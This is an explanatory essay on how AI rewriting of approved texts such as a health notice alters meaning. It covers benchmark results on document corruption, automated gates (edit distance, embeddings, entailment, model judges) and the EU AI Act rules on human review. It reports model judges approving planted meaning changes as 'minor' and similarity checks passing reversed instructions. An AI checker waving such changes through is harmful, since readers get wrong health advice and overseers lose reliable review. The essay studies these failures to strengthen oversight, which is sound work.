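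Every edit in the benchmark comes with an instruction that undoes it. In one case, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merges them back in date order. If both steps go well, the result should match the original, so the researchers didn't need experts to mark the edits. For each field, they wrote a program that compares the contents of the two documents. The recipe program treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same but heavily penalises a change to 800 g. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

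The researchers tested 19 models: 12 from OpenAI, two each from Anthropic and Google, and one each from Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. These were the best three:

| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Content intact after 20 edits | Runs with at least one critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

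These three models corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end, and the average across all 19 was about half. Scores have been rising quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. Models released since then probably lose less.

*Critical errors*, which are drops of at least ten points in a single round trip, account for 80% or more of the total damage. The documents mostly came through some round trips almost untouched and then lost a large part of their content in one, instead of declining gradually. The best models also tended to get content wrong instead of leaving it out. For the two Claude models, missing content explained only 22% to 27% of the loss. Wrong content is harder to notice than missing content because the document stays about the same length.

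The figure of a quarter of the content doesn't apply directly to something like the health notice, because the test documents were several pages long, the edits often reorganised them completely, the model had to ignore unrelated files, and nobody checked the text between edits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which followed a public discussion of the results, describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks between steps. The researchers also gave four models tools for reading, writing and running code, and all four did slightly worse, though the set-up was basic.

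In another respect, the benchmark may be too easy for the models. It leaves out shortening and changes of style, because no instruction could reliably restore the original afterwards. These are among the changes publishers most want to automate.

### The arithmetic of repeated edits

Suppose that each edit has a 0.99 probability of keeping a text's meaning, independently of the other edits, and that no edit repairs earlier damage. The probability that the meaning survives *n* edits is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.61 after 50 edits and about 0.5 after 69.

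Errors accumulate when software makes each new version of a notice from the one before. If each edit has a 1% chance of making the text wrong, the fiftieth version in such a chain is sound with probability 0.61. If the software instead makes all fifty versions directly from the approved notice, there is still a 39% chance that at least one is wrong, but each reader sees a text that has been edited only once and is sound with probability 0.99. Starting every new version from the approved one is therefore safer, and it takes almost no extra work.

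The figure of 0.99 is an assumption. It may be too low for spelling corrections, and by the measure Belem and colleagues used, it is far too high for paraphrases of research findings.

It is also doubtful that each edit carries an independent risk, based on a rough check against the two experiments. In 13.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on DELEGATE-52, the first round trip caused a critical error. If each of the other nine round trips had carried the same independent risk, 77% of runs would have had at least one critical error by the end, but only 49.7% did. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences on the first pass. Five independent passes at that rate would bring the figure to 67%, but it was actually 40%. With research findings, nearly all of the change came on the first pass.

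One likely reason is that some texts are much harder to edit than others. If 90 notices out of 100 are so simple that software never gets them wrong, and each edit to one of the other ten has a 10% chance of changing the meaning, the average failure rate on a first edit is still 1%. After fifty edits, though, about 90% of the notices are sound, instead of the 61% expected if every notice carried the same 1% risk per edit, and almost every difficult one has gone wrong. Reviewers would then do better to look for the difficult notices, perhaps by searching for conditions and qualifiers, than to check a random sample.

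Another reason is that once an edit removes the only "may" from a sentence, later edits can't remove it again. Repeating the same kind of edit also does less harm than making different kinds. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat one edit and its inverse ten times, 87.1% of the content survived, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied.

Dependence can also make things worse. Some errors in DELEGATE-52 damaged a document so badly that the model couldn't carry out later instructions. And if a publisher changes its software's instructions in a way that makes the software drop conditions, fifty notices could go wrong on the same afternoon, which is practically impossible according to the formula.

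### When edits stay faithful

Models did very well on some of the same tests. In DELEGATE-52, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content of Python programs after 20 edits. Ordinary prose was harder, but length made a big difference. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and 59.9% for documents ten times as long. Models also handled local changes, such as altering particular strings of text, better than splitting, merging or reclassifying a document. A short notice that needs a small correction is therefore close to the best case, especially if the software makes only one edit.

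Belem and colleagues also tested models on whole documents. Certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences from radiology reports, and in 15% to 25% of claims in research abstracts. The researchers haven't checked the whole-document version of their measure against human ratings as thoroughly as the single-sentence version, so comparisons between the two sets of results are uncertain.

Better instructions reduce changes in certainty, but many remain. Belem and colleagues told models rewriting research findings to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. The share of news versions with changed certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, and the share of paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the lean towards overstatement, so the models strengthened and weakened claims about equally often. That balance may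 help a publisher whose readers see hundreds of texts, but it does little for a patient who reads one notice and gets an overconfident version.

People who rewrite texts make these mistakes too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that around 30% of scientific findings are inflated when people report them in the media. They also applied their own measure to human-written news sentences about the findings they had given the models. Certainty had changed in 23.9% of these sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models' news versions. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the human writers had other goals and more context. News writers also have much more freedom than a copy editor correcting an approved text, so these figures don't measure how often a careful copy editor would change a claim by accident.

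## Testing automatically whether a change is minor

Models alter the certainty of so many sentences that a publisher can't assume an automatic edit is minor. But having someone check every edit would use up much of the time the software saves. One compromise is a *gate*, a program that compares each changed text with the approved version and lets only some changes through without review.

To use the gate for the health notice, the agency would first store the exact wording that the medical officer approved. When the software shortened or translated the notice, the gate would receive both texts and compute a score or a verdict. Depending on the result and on limits the agency set in advance, the gate would publish the change, send it to the medical officer, or refuse it and leave the approved version in place. Having both texts would give the gate a big advantage over detectors that receive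 only the final text, because nothing in the phone version shows that a condition is missing.

*BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a gate for software that tidies up chat messages before another program fact-checks them. If the tidied message scores too low, the fact-checker gets the original. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) presents a gate for AI systems that store short notes about conversations. It returns "uncheckable" when it can't match a note to anything in the conversation. A publisher's gate also needs an "uncheckable" result, because otherwise a text that the program couldn't check might be published as if it had passed.

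A gate's worst error is a *false approval*, which means judging that a changed text keeps the original meaning when it doesn't. Four kinds of test are available, and they fail in different ways.

### Edit distance

The simplest test measures how much of the wording changed. The abstract-editing experiment counted characters, but a gate can also count words and divide by the length of the longer text:

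> edit distance = fewest words inserted, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer text

Dropping "most" from the sentence about returning to work changes one of its 14 words, or 7%. The phone version loses five words (36%). The easy-reading version has 19 words and needs 12 changes, which gives 63%. The Spanish version scores 94% because the only word it shares with the English is "no". A test with a 10% limit would let through the version without "most" ("People can return to work") and stop the other three.

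But if the software deletes "no" from "if they have no fever", the distance is again 7%, and the notice now tells people with a fever that they can go to work. If the software instead moves the condition to the front ("If they have no fever, most people can return to work after five days"), the advice stays the same, but the distance is 71% because moving five words counts as five deletions and five insertions.

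The score also depends on how much text the gate compares. The five words missing from the phone version make up 36% of the sentence but only 2.5% of a 200-word notice. If the gate compared whole notices, it would publish the phone version.

Deleting one word can matter more than rewriting a paragraph. In English, reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it afresh changes nearly every word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found that in a small set of instructions, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and faithful full rewrites shared about 6%. A system that used a limit on edit distance would therefore tend to publish the reversals and stop the faithful rewrites. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, conclude that no such limit can separate edits that change a claim from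 edits that don't.

Edit distance is still useful for detecting when software has changed more than it was meant to. If a spelling corrector changes a third of a notice, something has gone wrong, regardless of what the new text means.

### Embedding similarity

A gate can also use embeddings, as the essay study did. It computes one list of numbers for the approved version (*u*) and one for the changed text (*v*), and then their *cosine similarity*:

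> cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *u*. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The gate publishes anything that scores above a threshold, such as 0.9.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small embedding model on 8,327 passages, each paired with a near-copy containing one wrong fact and a faithful rewrite in different words. For similarity to the original, the near-copies scored 0.99 on average and the faithful rewrites 0.83. The model ranked the near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites were at a disadvantage because they were about five times as long as the originals, but the near-copies also scored higher on average in the quarter of cases where the rewrites expanded the text least. After Adeola retrained the model specifically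 to recognise altered facts, it still ranked only 29% of cases correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Frias audited a working system that uses a similarity threshold to decide whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The system stopped none of the 56 changes that altered the meaning. One of them turned an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it. That pair scored 0.96, and the system stops only pairs that score below 0.60. A higher threshold would hardly have helped, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, in the same range as the harmful changes. The system did worst when "must" became "should" and when a quantity changed.

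These were small sets of short instructions written by a model and labelled by one person. Frias also found that the two best embedding models could tell reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared equally many words with the original. So embeddings contain information about meaning, but a single threshold applied to ordinary edits mostly measures wording. Embeddings seem particularly poor for doses and dates. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models averaged 54% accuracy on a task that depended on numerical details, where guessing gives 50%.

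### Entailment in both directions

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. Models trained to recognise entailment give each pair of texts a probability of entailment and a probability of contradiction.

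A gate needs to test entailment in both directions. Testing whether the approved version entails the changed text catches anything the software has added or overstated, and testing the reverse catches anything it has left out or weakened.

Checking only for missing content would not catch the problem in the phone version. "Most people can return to work after five days" is broader than the approved sentence, which covers only people without a fever, so the phone version entails the approved sentence. The approved sentence doesn't entail the phone version, because it doesn't cover people who still have a fever. The omission therefore shows up as an overstatement. The easy-reading version fails in the same direction, because it adds an instruction not to go to work with a fever.

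Park and Zubiaga combine several results into one score:

> score = 0.4 × E + 0.2 × S + 0.4 × (1 − C)

E is the lower of the two entailment probabilities, C is the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, and S is the cosine similarity. The gate accepts a rewrite that scores at least 0.50 if the next program only searches for evidence, or at least 0.70 if that program has to verify the claim.

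Suppose, with invented figures, that the phone version gets E = 0.2, S = 0.95 and C = 0.05. Its score is 0.08 + 0.19 + 0.38 = 0.65, which passes the lower threshold but not the higher one. A rewrite with no entailment at all could score up to 0.6 if it resembles the original and doesn't contradict it. This scoring may be fine for a search, where a bad rewrite does little harm. A publisher would do better to require each entailment probability to pass its own threshold.

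Entailment models also reject harmless changes. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) compared correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming the capital of France. The average score was only 0.29, although both answers in each pair said the same thing. In one example, Farquhar and colleagues' method separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year. Whether that difference matters depends on the text, and it clearly would in a notice about a clinic's opening day.

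Long texts cause further problems. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) reworded summaries without changing their meaning, yet the scores of six common measures changed, including two based on entailment. A model can also miss errors if the source is too long for it. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes summaries with a single altered fact, which the model missed because the relevant part of the source had been cut off. Comparing smaller pieces worked best in that study, but took about twenty times as much computation.

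Frias tried replacing the embedding test with an entailment model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.83 on one set of instructions and 0.53 on a set from a separate writing session.

### A model acting as judge

The most flexible test is to give a language model both texts and ask whether they mean the same thing. A model can compare a translation with its original. It can also assess instructions and tone, which entailment tests handle badly, in the case of instructions because a sentence like "stay at home" is neither true nor false. But a model may accept differences in meaning that the publisher would not.

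Kwon asked models whether a stored note would mislead someone who read it later. Of 20 notes that Kwon had flagged as misleading, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 missed 10. The models often explained that the note had kept the main fact, which was true, but the note had lost the "someone said" or "probably" that came with it. On a second set with deliberately unusual phrasing, Haiku caught 92%. Kwon was the only person who labelled the notes.

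Chen and colleagues had seven models judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims and had the models judge them again. The verdicts stayed the same after about 95% of harmless edits, but changed after only 32% of edits that made a claim broader or stronger. They changed after 45% of strengthened quantifiers (such as "some" becoming "most"), 38% of deleted conditions and 21% of deleted hedges. The models were comparing claims with evidence, so these percentages may not hold for an automatic check that compares two versions of a text. They are still relevant, because shortening a health notice is likely to remove conditions and hedges.

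The table applies the four tests to the five changes. The edit distances are exact, and the other entries are predictions based on how the tests work and on the experiments above.

| Change to the notice | Edit distance in the sentence | Embedding similarity | Entailment in both directions | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spelling correction** | 0% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| **"Most people" becomes "People"** | 7% | Passes | Depends on whether "people" means most or all | Could go either way |
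| **Phone version** | 36% | Probably passes | Fails | Could go either way |
| **Easy-reading version** | 63% | Could go either way | Fails | Probably passes, unless told to look for additions |
| **Spanish version** | 94% | Passes if the model knows both languages | Passes if the model knows both languages | Probably passes |

Entailment looks best here, but these are short, tidy sentences, and the medical officer might be happy with the easy-reading version that it rejects.

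### The same change inside a rewritten text

A judge that detects a changed word in an otherwise identical text may miss it when the rest of the text has changed too. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested this with 80 English passages on different topics, planting one change in each. Forty changes concerned possibility or necessity (such as "may" becoming "will"), 29 concerned frequency or quantity (such as "some" becoming "all"), and 11 concerned precision (such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent").

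The judges assessed each passage in three conditions. In the first, the planted change was the only difference from the original. In the second, the model Gemma 4 31B had reworded the rest of the passage but kept the sentence with the planted change word for word. The third used the same reworded passages and added a checklist to the judges' instructions. The judges had to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and to reject changes in certainty even if the gist was the same.

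Four models acted as judges. Each time, they were also given two controls, one that only added a heading and was harmless, and one that contradicted the original. The table gives the number of false approvals out of all valid verdicts.

| Judge | Planted change only | Rest of the passage rewritten | Rewritten, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
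| **GLM 5.3 Flash** | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Kaliutau measured the effect of rewriting only on passages for which a judge had given a valid verdict in both conditions. The rate of false approvals rose by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. Even GLM's increase is very unlikely to be chance. GLM rejected 17 changes when they appeared on their own but approved them in the rewritten passage, and it never did the opposite. If rewriting made no difference, all 17 verdicts would change in the same direction about once in 65,000 tries.

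The checklist helped DeepSeek most, cutting its false approvals by 76.0 points, compared with 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. One rewritten passage changed "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" to "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this change when it was shown alone but approved it within the passage, calling it a "minor" shift. With the checklist, it rejected the same passage and cited the change in frequency. It had evidently detected the change without the checklist but hadn't treated it as a reason to reject the passage.

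A single annotator chose the changes used in the experiment and decided that they altered the meaning, so the experiment doesn't show how many other readers would agree. Of the 960 planned verdicts, 36 were missing, mostly because the models' answers didn't fit the required format. Every effect keeps its direction under the least favourable assumptions about the missing verdicts, though GLM's rise could then be as small as 15 points. Only three of the eight comparisons met the standards for completeness and controls that Kaliutau had set beforehand.

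In 20 of 24 rewritten passages checked, the rewriting also seemed to have introduced another shift in meaning besides the planted one. A strict judge therefore had extra reasons to reject the rewritten passages, which makes the rise in false approvals more worrying. But judges using the checklist may also sometimes have rejected a passage for a different fault and missed the planted one.

We also don't know how many good rewrites the checklist would block. The only harmless change tested was an added heading, and GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of the 77 texts with that change. Full paraphrases that keep the meaning would be a much harder test. The judges were fairly small or low-cost models, and stronger ones may do better. Even so, adding a checklist takes almost no effort. It also seems wise to show the judge each changed sentence beside its original, as Kaliutau suggests for human reviewers,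 rather than two whole texts.

### Comparing with the approved version

A gate has to compare each new version of a text with the approved version, even if software has edited the text several times since approval. Suppose the limit is 5% of the words and ten successive edits each change 3%. If the gate compares each version only with the one before it, all ten edits pass, and together they can change up to 30% of the words. A comparison with the approved version would stop the second edit if it brought the total to 6%.

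Small changes in meaning can also add up. Software might turn "nearly all people" into "most people", then "many people", then "some people". A judge could reasonably call each step minor, even though "some" doesn't mean "nearly all". With embeddings, a similarity of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11.5 degrees between the two lists. Five such steps in the same direction add up to about 57 degrees, which is a similarity of only 0.54 with the approved version.

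Kwon's program can trace a chain of versions and report the step at which something was lost. In three test chains, it caught the gradual loss of hedges that used words on its list, because it gave a warning at the step that removed the last one. In a chain of paraphrases, though, it could no longer match the sentences and returned "uncheckable".

If the medical officer approves a changed notice, the new wording becomes the approved version, and later changes should be measured against it. Passing the gate must not make new wording the approved version, or the ten small edits would all pass again.

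### What goes out and what people review

A checker's usefulness depends on how common substantive changes are. In an invented example, software makes 1,000 changes, 20 of them substantive. The checker misses 40% of the substantive changes and wrongly flags 5% of the minor ones.

| | Sent to a person | Published unreviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Substantive changes** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Minor changes** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
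| **Total** | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

People review 61 changes instead of 1,000, and 8 substantive changes are published without review. Those 8 are less than 1% of the changes published without review, but the figure would have been only 2% without any checker. The checker reduces the number of reviews by 94% compared with reviewing everything, and the number of unreviewed substantive changes by 60% compared with publishing everything without review.

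The reviewers' job has also become harder in one way, because four out of five changes they receive are false alarms. If they missed two thirds of the real problems, as the doctors in the Biro experiment did, another 8 would go out, for a total of 16 out of 20. Reviewers who see the differences marked would probably miss fewer.

A more cautious setting might miss only 10% of the substantive changes but flag 30% of the minor ones. Then 2 substantive changes would go out unreviewed, and people would review 312 changes. The 251 extra reviews would catch 6 more substantive changes, which could be worth it for health advice but probably not for film listings.

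Now suppose the software rewrites notices more freely and 200 of the 1,000 changes are substantive. With the original error rates, people review 160 changes, and three quarters of the flags are correct. The checker looks far more accurate to its reviewers, yet 80 substantive changes go out unreviewed. Kwon also found that the share of correct flags depended on the material. The program's flags were right 73% of the time on one set of notes and 34% of the time on notes from business emails, where a lost hedge seldom mattered.

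A publisher can estimate its checker's error rates by testing it on copies of its texts with known changes inserted, as Kaliutau did, and on faithful rewrites to count false alarms. Someone other than the checker's developers should write these tests. One gate that Frias tried to repair scored 0.75 on its developers' test texts but 0.53, close to guessing, on texts from a separate writing session.

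### Protected spans and random audits

Software can catch some errors without judging meaning. A publisher can mark *protected spans*, pieces of the approved version that software may not alter, such as doses, dates, names and negations. The gate checks that each span is still there and sends the text to a person if one is missing. Software can also replace each span with a placeholder before the edit and put the original back afterwards, as Park and Zubiaga's does with web addresses, titles and acronyms.

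A protected number should include its unit, or "5 mg" could become "5 g" without failing the check. The gate also needs a list of permitted equivalents, because "five days" and "5 days" mean the same thing. For translations, it needs a list in each language.

Word lists work much better for some kinds of expression than for others. In Kwon's tests on texts that other people had annotated, a list of explicit negations found 94% of the negations. Lists found only 66% of hedges and 49% of phrases that attribute a claim to someone, because people express doubt and name their sources in too many ways to list. Kwon added forty phrases to catch a set of unusual hedges and attributions, which raised the share found from 25% to 92%, but the expanded list found only 14% on new examples.

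A change can keep the protected words and still alter the meaning. "Most people have no fever after five days and can return to work" keeps "most", "no fever" and "five days" but loses the "if". The gate would pass it unless the agency had also protected that word.

Random audits, in which a person checks a random selection of the changes that the gate has published, can catch kinds of error that nobody thought to protect against. Choosing difficult texts to check, as the previous section suggested, will usually find more errors for the same effort, but only a random selection gives a fair estimate of how many errors the gate lets through.

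Such audits need to be fairly large. In the invented example, 8 of the 939 published changes were substantive. An auditor who checks 100 of them has about a 40% chance of finding none of the 8, even if they never overlook an error. They would have to check about 300 changes and find no substantive ones before the agency could be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%.

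## Which changes need a new human approval

An agency that has measured how often its software changes the meaning of a text still has to decide which changes a person must approve. The AI Act partly determines this for some texts that organisations publish in the EU. The European Commission explained its interpretation of the Act in guidelines dated 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the relevant rules took effect.

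Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, and Article 50(4) requires deployers to label it if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Human review can exempt deployers from labelling. A text can fall under one duty but not the other. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the Act doesn't require marking for text that a model has only proofread, and that an article written entirely by AI can appear without a label.

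The health notice falls under the labelling duty because the Commission lists public health as a matter of public interest. The Act doesn't stop the agency from sending out a change that nobody has reviewed, but the agency may then have to label the text. So under the AI Act, only publishers that want to leave the label off need a new approval, though other laws may be stricter.

### What counts as a minor edit

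The exceptions for minor edits apply to providers' duty to mark text. In paragraph 90 of the guidelines, the European Commission defines *standard editing* as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. This includes removing obvious errors and fitting a text to requirements on layout, format or accessibility. An edit that materially affects meaning, style or intent does not count as standard editing.

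Paragraph 91 covers a separate exception, for systems that don't substantially alter the deployer's input or its meaning. The Commission lists factors to consider, such as format, style and effects on meaning, and asks for a judgement in each case rather than setting a threshold. Under paragraph 92, a model that can also write whole articles still qualifies for an exception when it makes only a minor alteration.

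The examples are more helpful than the definitions. The Commission exempts spelling corrections, translations, "minor stylistic polishing", format conversion and transcripts of conversations from marking, but not summaries or substantial rewriting. The rule has already changed once. The European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published in May, required translations to be marked.

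These tests depend on what the software did to the text, not on what it was asked to do. When the model was asked to make the health notice read more smoothly, it wrote "Most people have no fever after five days and can return to work". That edit was not minor, because it removed a condition, even though the request sounded like stylistic polishing.

### What counts as human review

In paragraphs 133 to 138, the European Commission says that a publisher can leave the label off only if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone has editorial responsibility for it. Reviewers must have relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. Paragraph 135 rules out spell-checks, cursory sign-offs,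 automated review and the mere existence of an editorial policy. The medical officer would meet this standard by comparing the notice with the agency's advice, but not by approving forty shortened notices in a minute.

Because automated review is excluded, a change that only the gate has checked has had no human review, however accurate the gate is. The agency can use the gate to choose which changes to send to the medical officer, but not to replace the officer. In one of the Commission's examples of inadequate review, an AI system generates an article, another reviews and edits it, and a person then checks only the grammar.

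Some lawyers had expected human review to require less. In 2025, the law firm Taylor Wessing described it as a limited compliance check that ends in a decision such as approval or rejection, and contrasted it with the deeper engagement of editorial control. The Commission's draft didn't make fact-checking a minimum requirement, and it mentioned review by AI only in an example, not in its general list of checks that don't count. The final guidelines still let a reviewer simply approve or reject a text, but only after examining its substance.

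An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold editorial responsibility, and readers should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them. EU media law uses the same term for effective control over what a media service publishes and how it is organised, whether or not national law makes anyone liable. According to paragraph 140, the two concepts may overlap but remain distinct, and media companies can rely on their existing editorial processes. At the health agency, the medical officer could do the review while the agency holds the responsibility.

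### Two readings of paragraph 136

Paragraph 136 deals with changes after approval in two sentences that don't quite match. The European Commission first says that when AI systems "modify, supplement, or reformulate" content after editorial sign-off, publishers must treat the result as AI-generated or manipulated. It then concludes that "any substantive AI intervention" after the review voids the exemption. Correcting the spelling of "recieve" modifies the text, so the first sentence covers it, but few people would call that correction substantive.

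The May draft contained no such paragraph. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the public consultation on that draft ended on 3 June 2026, so it didn't cover the new wording, which may be why nobody tidied that wording up.

On a *strict reading*, any AI edit after sign-off ends the exemption. The best argument for this is the text of the Act. Article 50(2) has an exception for standard editing, but Article 50(4) does not. The Act also exempts AI-generated content from labelling only if that content has undergone review, and nobody has reviewed the wording that the software added later. The law firm Heuking (2025) also observed that Article 50(4) doesn't distinguish between generating content from scratch and editing it. However, the firm was discussing deepfakes, and it added that standard edits such as filters need no disclosure as long as they don't make content falsely appear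 authentic.

On a *narrow reading*, only a substantive edit ends the exemption. Both sentences fit this reading, because the first can determine whether a text counts as AI-manipulated and the second whether it is still exempt from labelling. Suppose a reporter writes an article, an editor approves it, and AI then corrects a typo. The article might now count as AI-manipulated, but it would keep its exemption because the editor reviewed all the substance. The health notice was AI-generated from the start, so the first sentence does not affect it.

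Law firms have mostly summarised the paragraph this way. Paul Weiss writes that a "substantive AI edit" removes the exemption, William Fry also refers to substantive intervention, and Stephenson Harwood uses the word "material". Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) says, a little more cautiously, that a substantive intervention "can" void the exemption. In these short client summaries, the firms don't argue for one reading over the other. The European Commission's FAQ page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, doesn't mention changes after approval.

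The narrow reading is incomplete, though, because the European Commission doesn't define "substantive" in this part of the guidelines. The definition of minor edits in paragraphs 90 to 92 could be borrowed, but the Commission wrote it for marks, which let software detect where a text came from, whereas the exemption from labelling depends on whether a person has examined what the text says.

Translation shows why the borrowed definition may not fit. It counts as standard editing, so it needs no mark, but the Commission's example of a translated article that may go unlabelled specifies that a person has reviewed the translation. If every edit that needs no mark also preserved the exemption, an article reviewed in its original language wouldn't need that second review. The example doesn't prove that the review is always necessary, but a publisher would be unwise to rely on the list of edits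 that need no mark.

The readings give these results for three of the changes to the health notice:

| Change after approval | Strict reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| **"Recieve" becomes "receive"** | Exemption lost | Exemption kept |
| **"Most people" becomes "People"** | Exemption lost | Unclear, because the advice becomes somewhat more certain |
| **"If they have no fever" disappears** | Exemption lost | Exemption lost |

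Removing the fever condition changes the meaning of the notice, even if the agency did it only to fit a phone screen. The agency would therefore have a weak case for treating the cut as layout, which standard editing includes. It would have a better case for shortening "Most people" to "People", since readers may still understand "People" as a generalisation. But it would be relying on a fine point of English usage to avoid adding a label, when a second look by the medical officer would take very little effort.

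The Commission seems more likely to have meant the narrow reading. On the strict reading, the word "substantive" would add nothing, and an article that a person wrote and an editor checked could need a label because AI corrected one typo. An agency can avoid most of the uncertainty by running its AI spelling and grammar tools before the medical officer approves the text. If it has to use them afterwards, the officer can review the changed version, which should restore the exemption, though the Commission doesn't say so explicitly.

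Sometimes another company's AI makes the change, as when Google rewrote The Verge's headline without being asked. Paragraph 136 doesn't specifically cover this situation, but elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission places the labelling duty on whoever uses the AI system under their own authority. The search engine would then be responsible for its own wording, if the headline is informative enough to fall under the rule. A platform that only passes on text from others has no such duty.

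The Commission states in paragraph 5 that its guidelines are non-binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could adopt either reading or neither. Until it rules, publishers risk misinterpreting a duty whose breach can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Reviewing every change

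The simplest policy is that any change to a text voids its approval, so the text needs a new one. CrawlQ (2026), which sells software for producing marketing content, recommends this policy and argues that the record should identify the exact text a named reviewer approved. It also refused to build an "approve all" button, because it holds that reviewers should decide on each text separately. CrawlQ has a commercial interest in strict compliance, but the British drug industry's code of practice has long had a similar rule, which requires companies to certify promotional material in its final form and not amend it afterwards.

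The main advantage of this policy is that nobody has to decide whether a change is minor. The approved wording always matches what readers see, and the publisher is safe under either reading of paragraph 136. The extra work is easy to justify for a medicine dosage leaflet that may stay in use for a year.

Reviewing every change works much less well for a website that makes 1,000 small changes a week. At two minutes each, the reviews would take more than 33 hours. If nearly all the changes are corrected typos, reviewers will probably start to approve them without reading closely. The doctors who missed two thirds of the planted errors had only 18 messages to read. The policy could therefore lead to the cursory approval that the European Commission doesn't accept as review.

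The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists commented on an early draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026). They warned that the proposed procedures and records of human review would be difficult to implement. The final code is more lenient. According to Orrick, media companies may rely on their existing procedures, and other signatories need a policy and a named person or body with editorial responsibility but don't have to document each review.

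### Allowing listed kinds of change

A publisher can instead list the kinds of change that software may make without human approval. The European Commission takes this approach to marking by giving examples of standard editing. The Austrian public broadcaster ORF sorts its uses of AI into three categories, but its guidelines cover AI work in general and rely heavily on employees' judgement.

A list makes decisions predictable. The medical officer can approve it once, the people who run the software can enforce it, and nobody has to argue about a particular edit just before a deadline. Reviewers can also spend their time on the changes that are likely to matter.

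Permitting a kind of edit doesn't guarantee a particular result. In the student essay experiment, a request to correct grammar produced a sentence that reversed the writer's comparison. A list that permits "grammar corrections" would have allowed that change. The agency would do better to list results that software can verify. For example, it could permit the replacement of one word that isn't in the dictionary with a dictionary word that differs by no more than two letters, except in names, numbers and medicines. That rule allows the correction of "recieve" but not the rewritten comparison. The original word must be missing from the dictionary because the rule would otherwise allow "now" to become "not".

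Rules this narrow will exclude many harmless edits. Moving "if they have no fever" to the front of the sentence doesn't change the advice, but it is hard to write a rule that allows this and still blocks every harmful change of word order. A list therefore works best for small corrections, with all other changes going to a gate or a person.

### Approving variants in advance

If the agency knows it will need a short version for phones, the medical officer can approve one along with the full notice. The software then only has to choose between them, so a person has read every word before it is sent. The choice takes no time, which matters in an emergency. The weather service's translation software already does something similar when it reuses sentences that people have checked.

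Such a choice probably doesn't raise the problem in paragraph 136, because the software adds no new wording after approval. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the European Commission says that providers don't have to mark output that only reproduces or arranges existing content. That rule also concerns marks, but its reasoning seems to apply even better to a whole text that a person has reviewed.

Online advertising uses the method on a much larger scale. For Google's responsive search ads, an advertiser can supply up to 15 headlines and four descriptions, and the software shows up to three headlines and two descriptions at a time. If the advertiser supplies all 19 pieces, the software can make 15 × 14 × 13 × 4 × 3 = 32,760 different ads with three headlines and two descriptions, counting each order separately. The advertiser has approved every piece but can't realistically have read every combination.

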